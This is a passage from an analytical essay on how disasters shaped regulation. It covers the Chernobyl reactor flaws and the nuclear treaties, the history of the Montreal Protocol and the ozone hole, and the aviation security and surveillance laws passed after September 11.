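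Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation in Vienna, said his government had been slow because it had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would leave the country. If he was telling the truth, the treaty would have made less difference in April than Blix implied, because a government has to recognise an accident before it can report it.

In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, but no government reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, and Russia denied responsibility. The concentrations over Europe were too low to harm anyone, so even a country that had caused the release could have argued that it fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

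The assistance treaty is looser still. According to the summary in the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, countries must tell the agency which experts and equipment they could offer, but when a request comes, each decides whether to help and on what terms.

Both treaties deal with what happens after an accident, and neither has rules on how to design or run a reactor. A country could therefore comply fully with the notification treaty while operating a reactor exactly like the one that exploded at Chernobyl. That treaty now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

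### A reactor that sped up when its water boiled

A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which neutrons split uranium atoms and the atoms release more neutrons. The reaction works best if something slows the neutrons down. In most power reactors, ordinary water both slows the neutrons and carries away the heat, so the reaction weakens if the water boils off. The RBMK reactors at Chernobyl used graphite to slow the neutrons. Water cooled the core and also absorbed some neutrons. Steam absorbed fewer, so when the water boiled, the reaction sped up, produced more heat and boiled more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, where "voids" are steam bubbles.

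The danger depended on the fuel. With fresh fuel, losing all the water would have damped the reaction. With the partly used fuel of normal operation, it would have raised reactivity, the tendency of the chain reaction to grow, by four to five times the "delayed neutron fraction". That fraction is the share of neutrons, less than one percent, that appear seconds after an atom splits instead of at once. Operators can control a reactor because the chain reaction normally depends on these delayed neutrons to sustain itself, which slows changes in power. Once the added reactivity exceeds the fraction, the reaction can grow without them, and the power can multiply in well under a second.

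The emergency shutdown system also had a fault. Operators stop a reactor by dropping in rods that absorb neutrons, but most of the RBMK's rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out, and the reaction at the bottom of the core strengthened before it weakened. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

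On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The reactor's power had fallen far below the planned 700 megawatts of heat, and they had withdrawn nearly all the control rods to bring it back to 200. They ran the test at that level. The pumps slowed and more water boiled. When the operators triggered the emergency shutdown, the rods began to descend and the power surged. The IAEA's advisory group thought lowering the rods was probably decisive, but warned that nobody may ever know for certain what started the surge.

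Soviet engineers had known about the rods' effect since 1983, when it appeared at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes but did not make them. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had already pointed to the danger from steam, but nobody explained its causes to the operators at Chernobyl. This failure resembled the one before Three Mile Island, when instructions were not sent. The Soviet regulator was poorly placed to intervene because until 1984 it was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

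None of this was clear when governments adopted the treaties. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet specialists blamed the operators for an improbable series of violations and did not mention the defect in the rods. The IAEA's advisory group found their account plausible and repeated most of it. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, notes that Western nuclear professionals also emphasized human error while reassuring the public at home.

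The group revised its view six years later, in a report called INSAG-7. By then a Soviet commission had shown that the design broke Soviet safety rules, and that several of the operators' supposed violations, such as running the reactor below 700 megawatts, had broken no rule. INSAG-7 gives more weight to the design and the weak regulator, but still faults the operators for improvising the test when the reactor was in a condition they had not planned for.

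Governments could agree on early warning without knowing what caused the accident, because neighbouring countries need a warning whatever the cause. A reactor safety treaty written in September 1986 would have been based on a mistaken explanation of the accident.

### Who corrected the faults

The Soviet nuclear industry corrected the reactor's worst flaws itself. According to INSAG-7, it added up to 90 fixed neutron absorbers to each core and switched to more enriched fuel, which together reduced the effect of steam. It replaced the control rods with a better design and cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12. It also added a separate set of 24 fast rods that could act within 2.5 seconds, and set a minimum of 700 megawatts for steady operation. These are the measures that most directly reduced the chance of another Chernobyl. The advisory group wrote that it "has been told"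 of them, because it had not checked them itself.

Other countries had little leverage while the Soviet Union lasted. It had built the RBMK only on its own territory, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* notes, so no foreign customer or regulator could demand changes. This changed after 1991, when some of the reactors were in countries that wanted Western money or membership in the European Union. Ukraine shut the last reactor at Chernobyl in December 2000, after an agreement with the G7 and the European Commission. Lithuania closed both reactors at Ignalina, in 2004 and 2009, as a condition of joining the European Union. Russia kept others running with the modifications.

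### The plants that nobody built

Chernobyl also affected countries that had no reactors of this type. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) finds that the growth in nuclear plants fell sharply after the accident, especially in democracies. The paper treats the accident as a natural experiment, a sudden event that other countries did not cause, and compares construction in democracies and other countries before and after it. An earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), attributes the decline to longer construction delays in democracies. The slowdown was greater in countries with large fossil fuel reserves.

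The fossil fuel industry had an interest in the outcome. Its donations to US congressional candidates rose after Chernobyl and became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), an economist's commentary on the paper, gives this finding little weight, on the grounds that lobbying is just how democracy works.

Makarin and colleagues calculate that without Chernobyl the world would have had about 390 more nuclear plants. Countries burned more coal instead, and the dirtier air shortened people's lives. At roughly 800,000 years of life for each missing plant, they put the total loss at about 318 million years. If each of the roughly 4,000 people whom Russell counted as killed by Chernobyl lost forty years, the total would be 160,000 years. Even if the estimate for air pollution were a thousand times too high, the pollution would still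 have taken more years of life than the radiation.

There are good reasons to think this estimate is too high. The world had about 390 working nuclear plants in 1986, so the calculation implies that the accident prevented the construction of as many plants as already existed. Fossil fuels became much cheaper in the mid-1980s, electricity demand was growing more slowly than planners had expected, and American companies had stopped ordering reactors years earlier. Comparing democracies with other countries accounts for some of these factors, but only if construction in the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. The democracies had already built most of the world's plants, so they may have needed fewer new ones. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) argues that the accident was one of several causes of the slowdown. Makarin and colleagues also mark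 their draft as preliminary.

Even a much smaller effect would matter for judging what the shock changed. The 1986 treaties cost the builders of nuclear plants almost nothing, so they can't explain the decline. Public fear and domestic politics reduced nuclear power far more than the international rules did, mostly in countries whose reactors did not share the RBMK's faults. Qian finds that the delays also kept older, less safe plants running longer.

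### WANO and the convention of 1994

International work on preventing accidents came later. In 1986 Blix planned to increase the IAEA's voluntary plant reviews from three a year to about twenty by 1988, and said the agency would consider mandatory minimum safety standards. The reviews expanded, but the IAEA's members never made the standards mandatory.

In May 1989 nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. They modelled it on INPO, with teams of engineers from other companies visiting plants and writing confidential reports. WANO could reach the people who ran Soviet reactors, which a treaty between governments could not easily do. It had less leverage over operators than INPO did, because it had no powerful national regulator behind it and no insurer that charged badly run plants more.

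The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in June 1994 and in force from October 1996, was the first of these treaties to deal with how countries build and run their plants. It requires countries to have a regulator that is effectively separate from anyone promoting nuclear power, to analyse the safety of each plant, and to learn from earlier mishaps. These duties correspond quite closely to the failings identified in INSAG-7. A country that cannot bring an old plant up to standard should close the plant "as soon as practically possible", though it may take its energy needs and the economic effects into account.

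The weakness of the Convention on Nuclear Safety is enforcement, since it provides for no inspections or sanctions. Instead, every three years each country writes a report on its own plants, the others send questions, and they all meet in Vienna to discuss the answers. The drafters hoped countries would improve their plants to avoid embarrassment in front of their peers. This works only if a government minds being embarrassed and its report reveals the problem.

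### Fukushima

Japan had taken part in these reviews from the start. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and disabled its cooling, and three reactors melted down. The plant's defences were designed for a wave of less than six metres. The operator's own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company had not acted on this. After twelve years of reviews, the regulator still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, despite the convention's rule on separating the two roles.

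The 2011 Fukushima accident received the highest rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl. Japan shut down all its reactors for a time, set up a more independent regulator in 2012 and wrote stricter rules on earthquakes and tsunamis. The international response was much weaker. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, proposed that the agency choose plants at random for safety reviews. The action plan that the agency's members endorsed in September 2011 only encouraged them to invite reviewers.

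Switzerland then proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required countries to design new plants so that an accident would not cause long-term contamination outside the site, and to apply the same aim to improvements at existing plants. The United States and Russia opposed it. American officials argued that ratification would take years and leave countries bound by different rules. At a conference in Vienna in February 2015, the parties dropped the amendment and adopted a non-binding declaration of similar principles.

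The IAEA was at least as capable after Fukushima in 2011 as it had been after Chernobyl in 1986, and governments already had a binding treaty they could amend. But most of the radioactive material blew out over the Pacific, so other countries suffered little direct harm. Governments also already had an early-warning treaty. The remaining issue was the safety of the plants themselves, and a binding rule on that could force owners to spend heavily on reactors already running.

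## The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a profitable family of chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The nuclear treaties of 1986 had placed few demands on the companies that ran reactors.

The dates do not fit the popular story that one discovery brought about the Montreal Protocol. Besl, in *By Fighting the Ozone Hole, We Accidentally Saved Ourselves*, writes that British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985, that world leaders "swiftly assembled", and that the United Nations agreed to ban the chemicals two years later. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list for AI policy researchers, names both the Montreal Protocol and the earlier Vienna Convention as results of the discovery.

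| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland publish the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans |
| March 22, 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, which sets no limits on CFCs |
| May 16, 1985 | Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin report the ozone hole |
| September 16, 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol |
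| March 15, 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, blames CFCs for the hole |
| March 24, 1988 | DuPont, the largest producer, promises to stop making CFCs |
| June 1990 | Governments meeting in London agree to end CFC use in industrial countries by 2000 |

Countries adopted the Vienna Convention eight weeks before the paper reporting the ozone hole came out, so the discovery cannot have caused it. It is harder to tell whether the discovery caused the Montreal Protocol.

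### Eleven years without a hole

Molina and Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, had wondered where CFCs end up. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, soon loses it, and then reacts with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way. Since ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, the hypothesis implied serious harm, but nobody had yet measured any ozone loss.

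The United States acted anyway. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere", a standard that did not require proof. The spray-can ban followed the next year, and Canada, Sweden and Norway brought in similar ones. These bans were fairly easy because other propellants existed and American shoppers had already started to avoid CFC sprays.

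International talks began soon afterwards under the UN Environment Programme. The United Nations history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* dates the negotiating group to 1981 and the first specific proposal to control CFCs to 1983. Each side proposed a measure it had already adopted, in effect leaving the other to bear the cost. The Nordic countries, Canada and the United States wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, while the European Community offered a limit on production capacity that left its factories room to grow.

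Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, describes in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) how close the European governments were to their chemical companies. He told a US Senate committee that his team once came across an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Many other governments were indifferent. An Indian diplomat told him that ozone was a rich man's problem and needed a rich man's solution.

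The delegates in Vienna could not agree on controls, so they settled for a treaty on research and cooperation. ADST, an American archive of diplomatic history, calls it a simple framework that "said very little about emissions". The delegates also resolved to reopen talks on controls and aim for a protocol in 1987, and this turned out to matter more than anything in the convention. Governments had therefore set the deadline they met in Montreal before the ozone hole became news.

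### A hole without an explanation

Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin worked for the British Antarctic Survey, which had measured ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s. They found that Antarctic springtime ozone had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s. Benedick writes that they hesitated to publish because the result looked too fantastic. He also writes that American and Japanese satellites had missed the collapse because their software rejected such low readings as errors. NASA scientists have since said that the software only flagged the readings for checking.

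The public quickly took notice of the ozone hole. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* (2021) describes a worldwide media sensation, with fears for the scientists at the South Pole and rumours that sheep were going blind.

Scientists disagreed about what caused the ozone hole. Some blamed CFCs, others thought changing winds were bringing up ozone-poor air from below, and others suspected chemicals produced by the recent peak in solar activity. Existing models of CFCs and ozone had not predicted a hole in that place or season. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the step that turned out to be missing from the models. Thin clouds form in the extreme cold of the polar winter, and reactions on their particles turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that attack ozone when the sunlight returns.

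In August and September 1987, NASA flew a converted spy plane from southern Chile into the ozone hole to test whether winds or reactive chlorine had caused it. If winds were responsible, ozone should not have fallen as reactive chlorine rose. On September 16, the day governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the plane's instruments recorded ozone dropping steeply just where reactive chlorine rose. NASA announced its first results about two weeks later.

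### Three accounts of the 1987 treaty

Benedick says the hole played little part in the treaty. He testified that most scientists at the time of the negotiations saw it as an anomaly that might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no clear loss of ozone over the populated middle latitudes, and the models predicted none there for at least two decades. He calls the treaty "preventive action on a global scale" and says it was not a response to harmful events.

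Benedick's account explains the text of the treaty well. The United States opened by asking for cuts of 95 percent in stages, the European Community wanted little more than a freeze, and they compromised on 50 percent. No one derived that figure from conditions over Antarctica. But Benedick is hardly a neutral witness. His account gives more credit to diplomacy, including his own, and in 2005 he was using it to urge senators to act on climate change before the evidence was complete.

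Karen Litfin, a political scientist, disagrees in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). She argues that the hole changed how people talked about the risk even before its cause was known. It made the models appear to underestimate the danger, which strengthened the case for caution. EPA officials and others, whom she calls knowledge brokers, also moved the discussion from forecasts of ozone loss to the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere, which was clearly rising whichever forecast was right.

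Something besides the scientific forecasts must have moved American policy on CFCs. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 18 percent of the ozone layer. By 1984 it had cut the estimate to between 2 and 4 percent, and a large international assessment finished in 1985 raised it again, to as much as 9 percent. So when the United States asked for cuts of 95 percent, the official forecasts of ozone loss were lower than they had been seven years earlier.

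Something other than the ozone hole may have triggered the Protocol. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA for failing to follow up the spray-can ban, and a settlement required the agency to decide on further rules by November 1987. The hole also did little to change the positions of the governments most resistant to controls. Britain, whose scientists had found the hole, still opposed serious controls, and Benedick says the British government stopped funding the Antarctic team for political reasons. American chemical companies replaced the funding because they wanted the question settled. If the hole had transformed the debate as much as Litfin believes, Europe's position should have shifted further by September 1987.

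Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, gives a third account in *Protecting the Ozone Layer: Science and Strategy* (2003), stressing how governments assessed evidence about both the atmosphere and substitutes for CFCs. New findings changed few minds as long as every side could quote its own scientists. The 1985 assessment, by about 150 scientists from many countries, made it harder for each side to do so. Before 1987 there was no comparable assessment of the technology, and governments relied on producers for information on what could replace CFCs and at what price. The protocol then set up expert panels that included engineers from companies that used CFCs, and these engineers kept finding that their industries could phase the chemicals out sooner than expected. Parson's account explains the later tightening of the treaty better than its adoption.

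The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Benedick is right that the hole did not start the talks, set their deadline or supply their numbers. Litfin is probably right that it made strong controls easier to defend, though an influence through mood and argument is hard to prove from the record. Without the hole, countries would most likely still have agreed on a protocol around 1987, perhaps with smaller cuts.

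### Whether the substitutes came first

The record mostly contradicts the claim that DuPont supported the treaty because the company already had profitable substitutes. People who doubt that the treaty is a useful precedent often make this claim.

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if scientists showed that CFCs were a health hazard, and it began looking for alternatives. It identified several promising compounds but cut back the work around 1980, when new American rules no longer seemed likely. The alternatives would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay that while CFCs were legal.

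In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users, said it would accept international controls. DuPont did the same and estimated that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. They changed position partly because of growing scientific agreement and partly because the EPA's deadline led American companies to expect new rules at home, which they did not want European competitors to escape. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), add that DuPont could see a commercial advantage in controls that would make customers buy newer and more expensive chemicals, which it was better placed than most companies to invent.

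So DuPont knew of candidate chemicals before it expected regulation, but developed them for sale only afterwards. Benedick says that the treaty's targets were at first beyond the best available technology, and that its main effect was to signal to companies that research on alternatives would be profitable. Four months after the treaty was signed, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for CFC substitutes. AT&T announced that it could clean circuit boards with a solvent made from citrus fruit, and IBM and Motorola redesigned processes to work without CFCs. Spray can makers, by contrast, already had alternatives in the 1970s, which probably helps explain why governments banned CFCs in spray cans first.

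In 1987, opponents within the Reagan administration tried to reverse the American position and suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Congress and the press ridiculed the idea, and Reagan sided with the negotiators. Benedick notes that American industry stayed out of the opponents' campaign.

### March 1988 and London

The hole had a much clearer effect once scientists knew its cause. On March 4, 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three senators who had reminded the company of its 1975 promise, saying that the evidence did not yet call for dramatic cuts. On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel reported that CFCs had caused the ozone loss over Antarctica, and that ozone over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere had also fallen, by 1.7 to 3 percent since 1969. Nine days later DuPont said it would stop making CFCs by about the end of the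 century.

The date of DuPont's change of mind is unusually clear. An agreed explanation persuaded the company, almost three years after the first headlines. The panel's finding on the northern hemisphere may have mattered as much as the hole, because DuPont's customers lived there.

The findings also showed that the 1987 cuts were too small. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect, but past that point the ozone collapsed every spring. By 1988 the level was about 3 parts per billion. Holding it there would have made the hole permanent, so governments had to bring chlorine back down to about 2. Because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades or longer, halving emissions would not have stopped the rise. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 1990 that holding concentrations of the two main CFCs steady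 would take emissions cuts of 70 to 85 percent.

Only a phase-out could meet the new goal of closing the ozone hole, so Britain dropped its opposition, and in March 1989 the European Community agreed to end CFC production by 2000. The London meeting of 1990 adopted that date for all industrial countries and put more chemicals under control. It also created a fund to pay poorer countries for the cost of switching, which brought in China and India, the two largest developing countries, after they had refused to join without it.

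### Why the rules fit

The Montreal Protocol targeted its hazard more directly than the rules in the earlier cases did. It limited CFCs and halons (a related group of fire-fighting chemicals), both of which were destroying the ozone layer.

The Montreal Protocol had a good aim, but its original cuts were too small. It succeeded because governments could easily tighten it. They can speed up the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds every member without new ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment that each country ratifies. Expert panels regularly report on the atmosphere and on alternatives to the controlled chemicals, so members have evidence for their decisions. The list has grown from 8 chemicals to more than 90. Members may not trade controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive.

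Enforcement has also been better than under the nuclear conventions, partly because anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air without relying on a government's word. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, used in foam, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal ones, and by 2019 emissions had dropped again.

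### The world without the treaty

In *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues estimated what the controls achieved by modeling the atmosphere's chemistry and climate with production of ozone-destroying chemicals growing 3 percent a year from the 1970s on. The simulated world lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, and ozone holes opened over both poles. By about 2060, the power of summer sunlight to burn skin in the northern middle latitudes had more than doubled.

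IISD credits the treaties with preventing 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer in the United States alone. Such estimates include people born as late as 2100, so most of the prevented deaths would have occurred in the future.

The simulation shows how much danger there was, but it exaggerates the 1987 treaty's own effect because in it governments do nothing for eighty years while the ozone layer disappears. The Antarctic hole grew every few years through the late 1980s, and some kind of ban would surely have followed. A fairer comparison is with a treaty that came five or ten years later. That delay would still have done harm, because chlorine released in those years would have stayed in the air for much of this century.

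### A slow recovery with some gaps

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment of ozone depletion every four years. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies stay in place. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, following an executive summary, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

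A single year's hole is weak evidence about this trend. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring (NOAA, 2026). NOAA attributed the 2026 hole's size to unusually strong winds circling Antarctica, which trapped cold air. Newman estimated that the same weather would have produced a hole about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels. *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) reports that the researchers expect recovery in the 2070s, somewhat later than the 2022 assessment estimated.

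The treaty still lets companies make ozone-destroying substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals, because the negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that these leaks are slowing the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstocks and spacecraft debris together could delay it by up to ten years. The treaty's members could narrow this exemption the same way they have tightened the rest of the treaty, but the chemical companies that depend on feedstocks would have to agree to measures that many of them have so far avoided.

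### Kigali

The best-known substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone. But some HFCs warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so the treaty contributed to climate change while solving the ozone problem.

CFCs also warm the climate more than HFCs do. Over a century, a kilogram of CFC-12, the standard refrigerant of the 1980s, warms the planet about seven times as much as a kilogram of HFC-134a, which replaced it in most refrigerators and cars. IISD cites an estimate that the Montreal Protocol delayed the growth of human influence on the climate by 7 to 12 years. HFCs were a problem because their use was growing, as billions of people in hot countries were beginning to buy air conditioners.

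In October 2016, at a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, the Montreal Protocol's members agreed to amend the treaty to reduce HFCs in stages. HFCs do not harm ozone, but the members reasoned that the treaty should cover them because it had created the market for them. According to WMO, 164 parties have ratified the amendment, which should prevent up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

No sudden discovery preceded the Kigali Amendment. Small island states proposed controls on HFCs in 2009, and countries then negotiated for seven years under the Montreal Protocol, which already had a fund, expert panels and a record of success. The largest American producers supported the amendment, as they had supported controls in 1986, and this time they had patented the next generation of refrigerants before the talks ended.

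## The September 11 attacks and the rules on aviation and surveillance

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda used four American airliners as weapons. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died. Unlike the thalidomide injuries to children and the Chernobyl explosion, the attacks were deliberate. The aircraft were not defective, and governments had already regulated air travel for decades.

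A terrorist group can study new security rules and choose another method, so a rule can stop an exact repeat of an attack and still do little about terrorism. Rules on drugs or CFCs do not face this problem, because a chemical behaves the same way before and after it is regulated.

### A commission that expected bombs

TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Many people suspected a bomb or a missile, and eight days later President Clinton announced a commission on aviation safety and security under Vice President Al Gore. Investigators eventually blamed fuel vapour in one of the plane's tanks. The main American effort of the 1990s to improve aviation security therefore began with a mistaken belief about the cause of the crash.

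The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security sent President Clinton twenty recommendations on security in September 1996, and a month later Congress provided more than $400 million, much of it for machines that detect explosives. The commission's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) warned that the United States itself had become a target and that some terrorists were "not afraid to die in carrying out their designs". It also said that earlier efforts had stalled because the government and the airlines could not agree on who should pay, whether the measures worked, or how much they would delay passengers.

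The commission's own proposals faced similar problems. In 1996 it wanted airlines to begin matching every checked bag to a passenger on board, so that nobody could send a bomb on a flight without boarding. Aviation Week's *Gore Commission Weighs In On User Funding, Backs Off On Baggage Matching* reported that the final version covered only passengers whom the airline had selected at random or by profiling. According to FlightGlobal, airlines applied almost all the recommendations to international flights but not to domestic ones. All four planes hijacked on September 11 were on domestic routes.

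The commission also wanted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify the private companies that screened passengers. The FAA started writing a rule in 1997 but had not put it into force by September 2001. Screeners then had about twelve hours of training, and airlines screened only 5 percent of checked bags, as Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon report in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (2007).

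Even without these delays, the commission's recommendations probably would not have prevented the attacks. The profiling system it had endorsed was working on September 11 and picked out roughly half of the hijackers. But the system was meant to catch bombers, so it led only to extra precautions with their luggage. The FAA allowed small knives in the cabin, and airlines trained crews to cooperate with hijackers until the plane landed. The commission's 57 recommendations did not include stronger cockpit doors, which the Israeli airline El Al already used.

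### Seventeen days to a binding resolution

The UN Security Council acted first, unanimously adopting Resolution 1373 on September 28, 2001. The resolution obliged countries to criminalize the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and refuse them shelter. Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the resolution bound all 189 members without requiring ratification.

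Most of the financial duties came from a treaty that the General Assembly had adopted in December 1999. It needed 22 ratifications to take effect and had four by September 2001. After the attacks, these duties became binding on all governments, most of which had been ignoring the treaty. At the end of October the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 had set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, added eight recommendations on terrorist financing. Chatham House lists financial monitoring among the main changes in international governance that followed the attacks.

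The financial rules did not fit the plot particularly well. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, estimated that al-Qaeda spent $400,000 to $500,000 on it over about two years. The hijackers received ordinary bank transfers and opened accounts in their own names. A bank can notice a drug trafficker depositing millions, but it has little reason to question a few thousand dollars sent to a man who says he is a student. The new rules were better suited to groups that raise money for years, and to tracing accomplices after an attack. Another weakness was that Resolution 1373 did not define terrorism, so each government could decide whom to call a terrorist.

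### Powers that Congress had already refused

President Bush signed the USA Patriot Act on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the attacks. The Senate had passed it by 98 votes to 1 and the House by 357 to 66. It moved so quickly because officials had already sought many of its surveillance powers before the attacks.

After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration asked Congress to allow broader use of roving wiretaps, which follow a person from one phone to another without a new court order for each phone. Congress left this out of its 1996 antiterrorism law, loosened the rules for criminal cases in 1998, and extended roving wiretaps to foreign intelligence cases in the Patriot Act. In 2000 the White House proposed applying the rules for tracing phone calls to email and other internet traffic, but Congress did not pass this until the Patriot Act. Much of the act's long section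 on money laundering came from bills that had stalled in the Senate.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which later became the law's most controversial part, expanded an existing power. Since 1998 the FBI had been able to ask a special court for the records of four kinds of business, including hotels and car rental firms, in foreign intelligence cases. Section 215 let it ask for "any tangible things" from anyone. The Justice Department was the policy entrepreneur, with proposals that legislators had rejected on privacy grounds but would now accept. Many members of Congress still worried about abuse, so they made a number of the surveillance powers expire at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them.

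The provisions on sharing information most closely matched the failure. The CIA had known since early 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the hijackers, had an American visa, but it did not put him on a watchlist until August 2001. An FBI criminal investigator then asked to help look for him, but headquarters refused, citing restrictions on passing intelligence to criminal investigators. The Patriot Act relaxed those restrictions. The new law was only part of the remedy, however, because the 9/11 Commission found that officials had thought the old rules forbade more than they did.

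### Federal screeners and checked bags

The Aviation and Transportation Security Act followed on November 19, 2001. It created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), gave it a year to put federal screeners in all 429 commercial airports, and required it to screen all checked bags by the end of 2002. It also called for stronger cockpit doors and more air marshals, the armed officers who travel among the passengers.

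The TSA met the deadline for passenger screening. By January 1, 2003, more than 90 percent of checked bags were going through electronic screening, and the agency had 56,000 screeners, compared with about 16,200 private ones before the attacks. It gave its screeners over a hundred hours of training, and Blalock and colleagues note that higher pay also reduced turnover.

The fit between the new screening rules and the attacks is less impressive. Better-trained screeners would still have let the hijackers' small knives through in 2001, because the knives were legal. The TSA banned them, but a ban depends on screeners finding the prohibited items, and in 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried fake bombs and weapons past TSA checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Checked bags played no part in the attacks, but September 11 made it politically possible to screen them for an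 older and quite different threat, bombs like the one that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 and killed 270 people. Airlines had resisted paying to prevent such bombings.

### Doors and air marshals

The change that most directly addressed the hijackings was in how people expected a hijacking to end. It cost nothing and came before any new rule. Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, quote the airline pilot Patrick Smith, who thinks the hijackers mainly took advantage of everyone's belief that a hijacking would end in negotiations. Passengers on the fourth plane learned by phone what had happened to the others and attacked the hijackers. After September 11, nobody expected negotiations.

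Strengthened cockpit doors address the same danger. The FAA gave airlines until April 9, 2003, to install them on more than 6,000 planes. The United States also expanded its air marshal service from a few dozen officers in 2001 to what Stewart and Mueller put at 2,500 to 4,000 several years later.

Stewart, an engineer, and Mueller, a political scientist, worked out in 2008 what each measure cost for every life it saved:

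*Cost per life saved = annual cost ÷ (deaths per year without the new measures × share of the risk that the measure removes)*

Stewart and Mueller assumed that without the new measures, terrorists would repeat September 11 in the United States once every ten years, killing 3,000 people each time, or an average of 300 a year. They also assumed that intelligence, airport checks and other precautions before boarding removed half of the risk. They divided the remaining half equally among passengers and crew who fight back, cockpit doors, and air marshals, giving each 16.67 percent. They then reduced the marshals' share to 1.67 percent because they estimated only a one in ten chance that marshals would be on a given plane.

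The doors cost about $40 million a year. Reducing 300 deaths by 16.67 percent saves 50 lives, at $800,000 each. The marshals cost about $900 million a year, including the seats that airlines give up for them. Reducing 300 deaths by 1.67 percent saves 5 lives, at $180 million each. American regulators usually consider a safety measure worthwhile if it costs no more than $1 million to $10 million per life saved.

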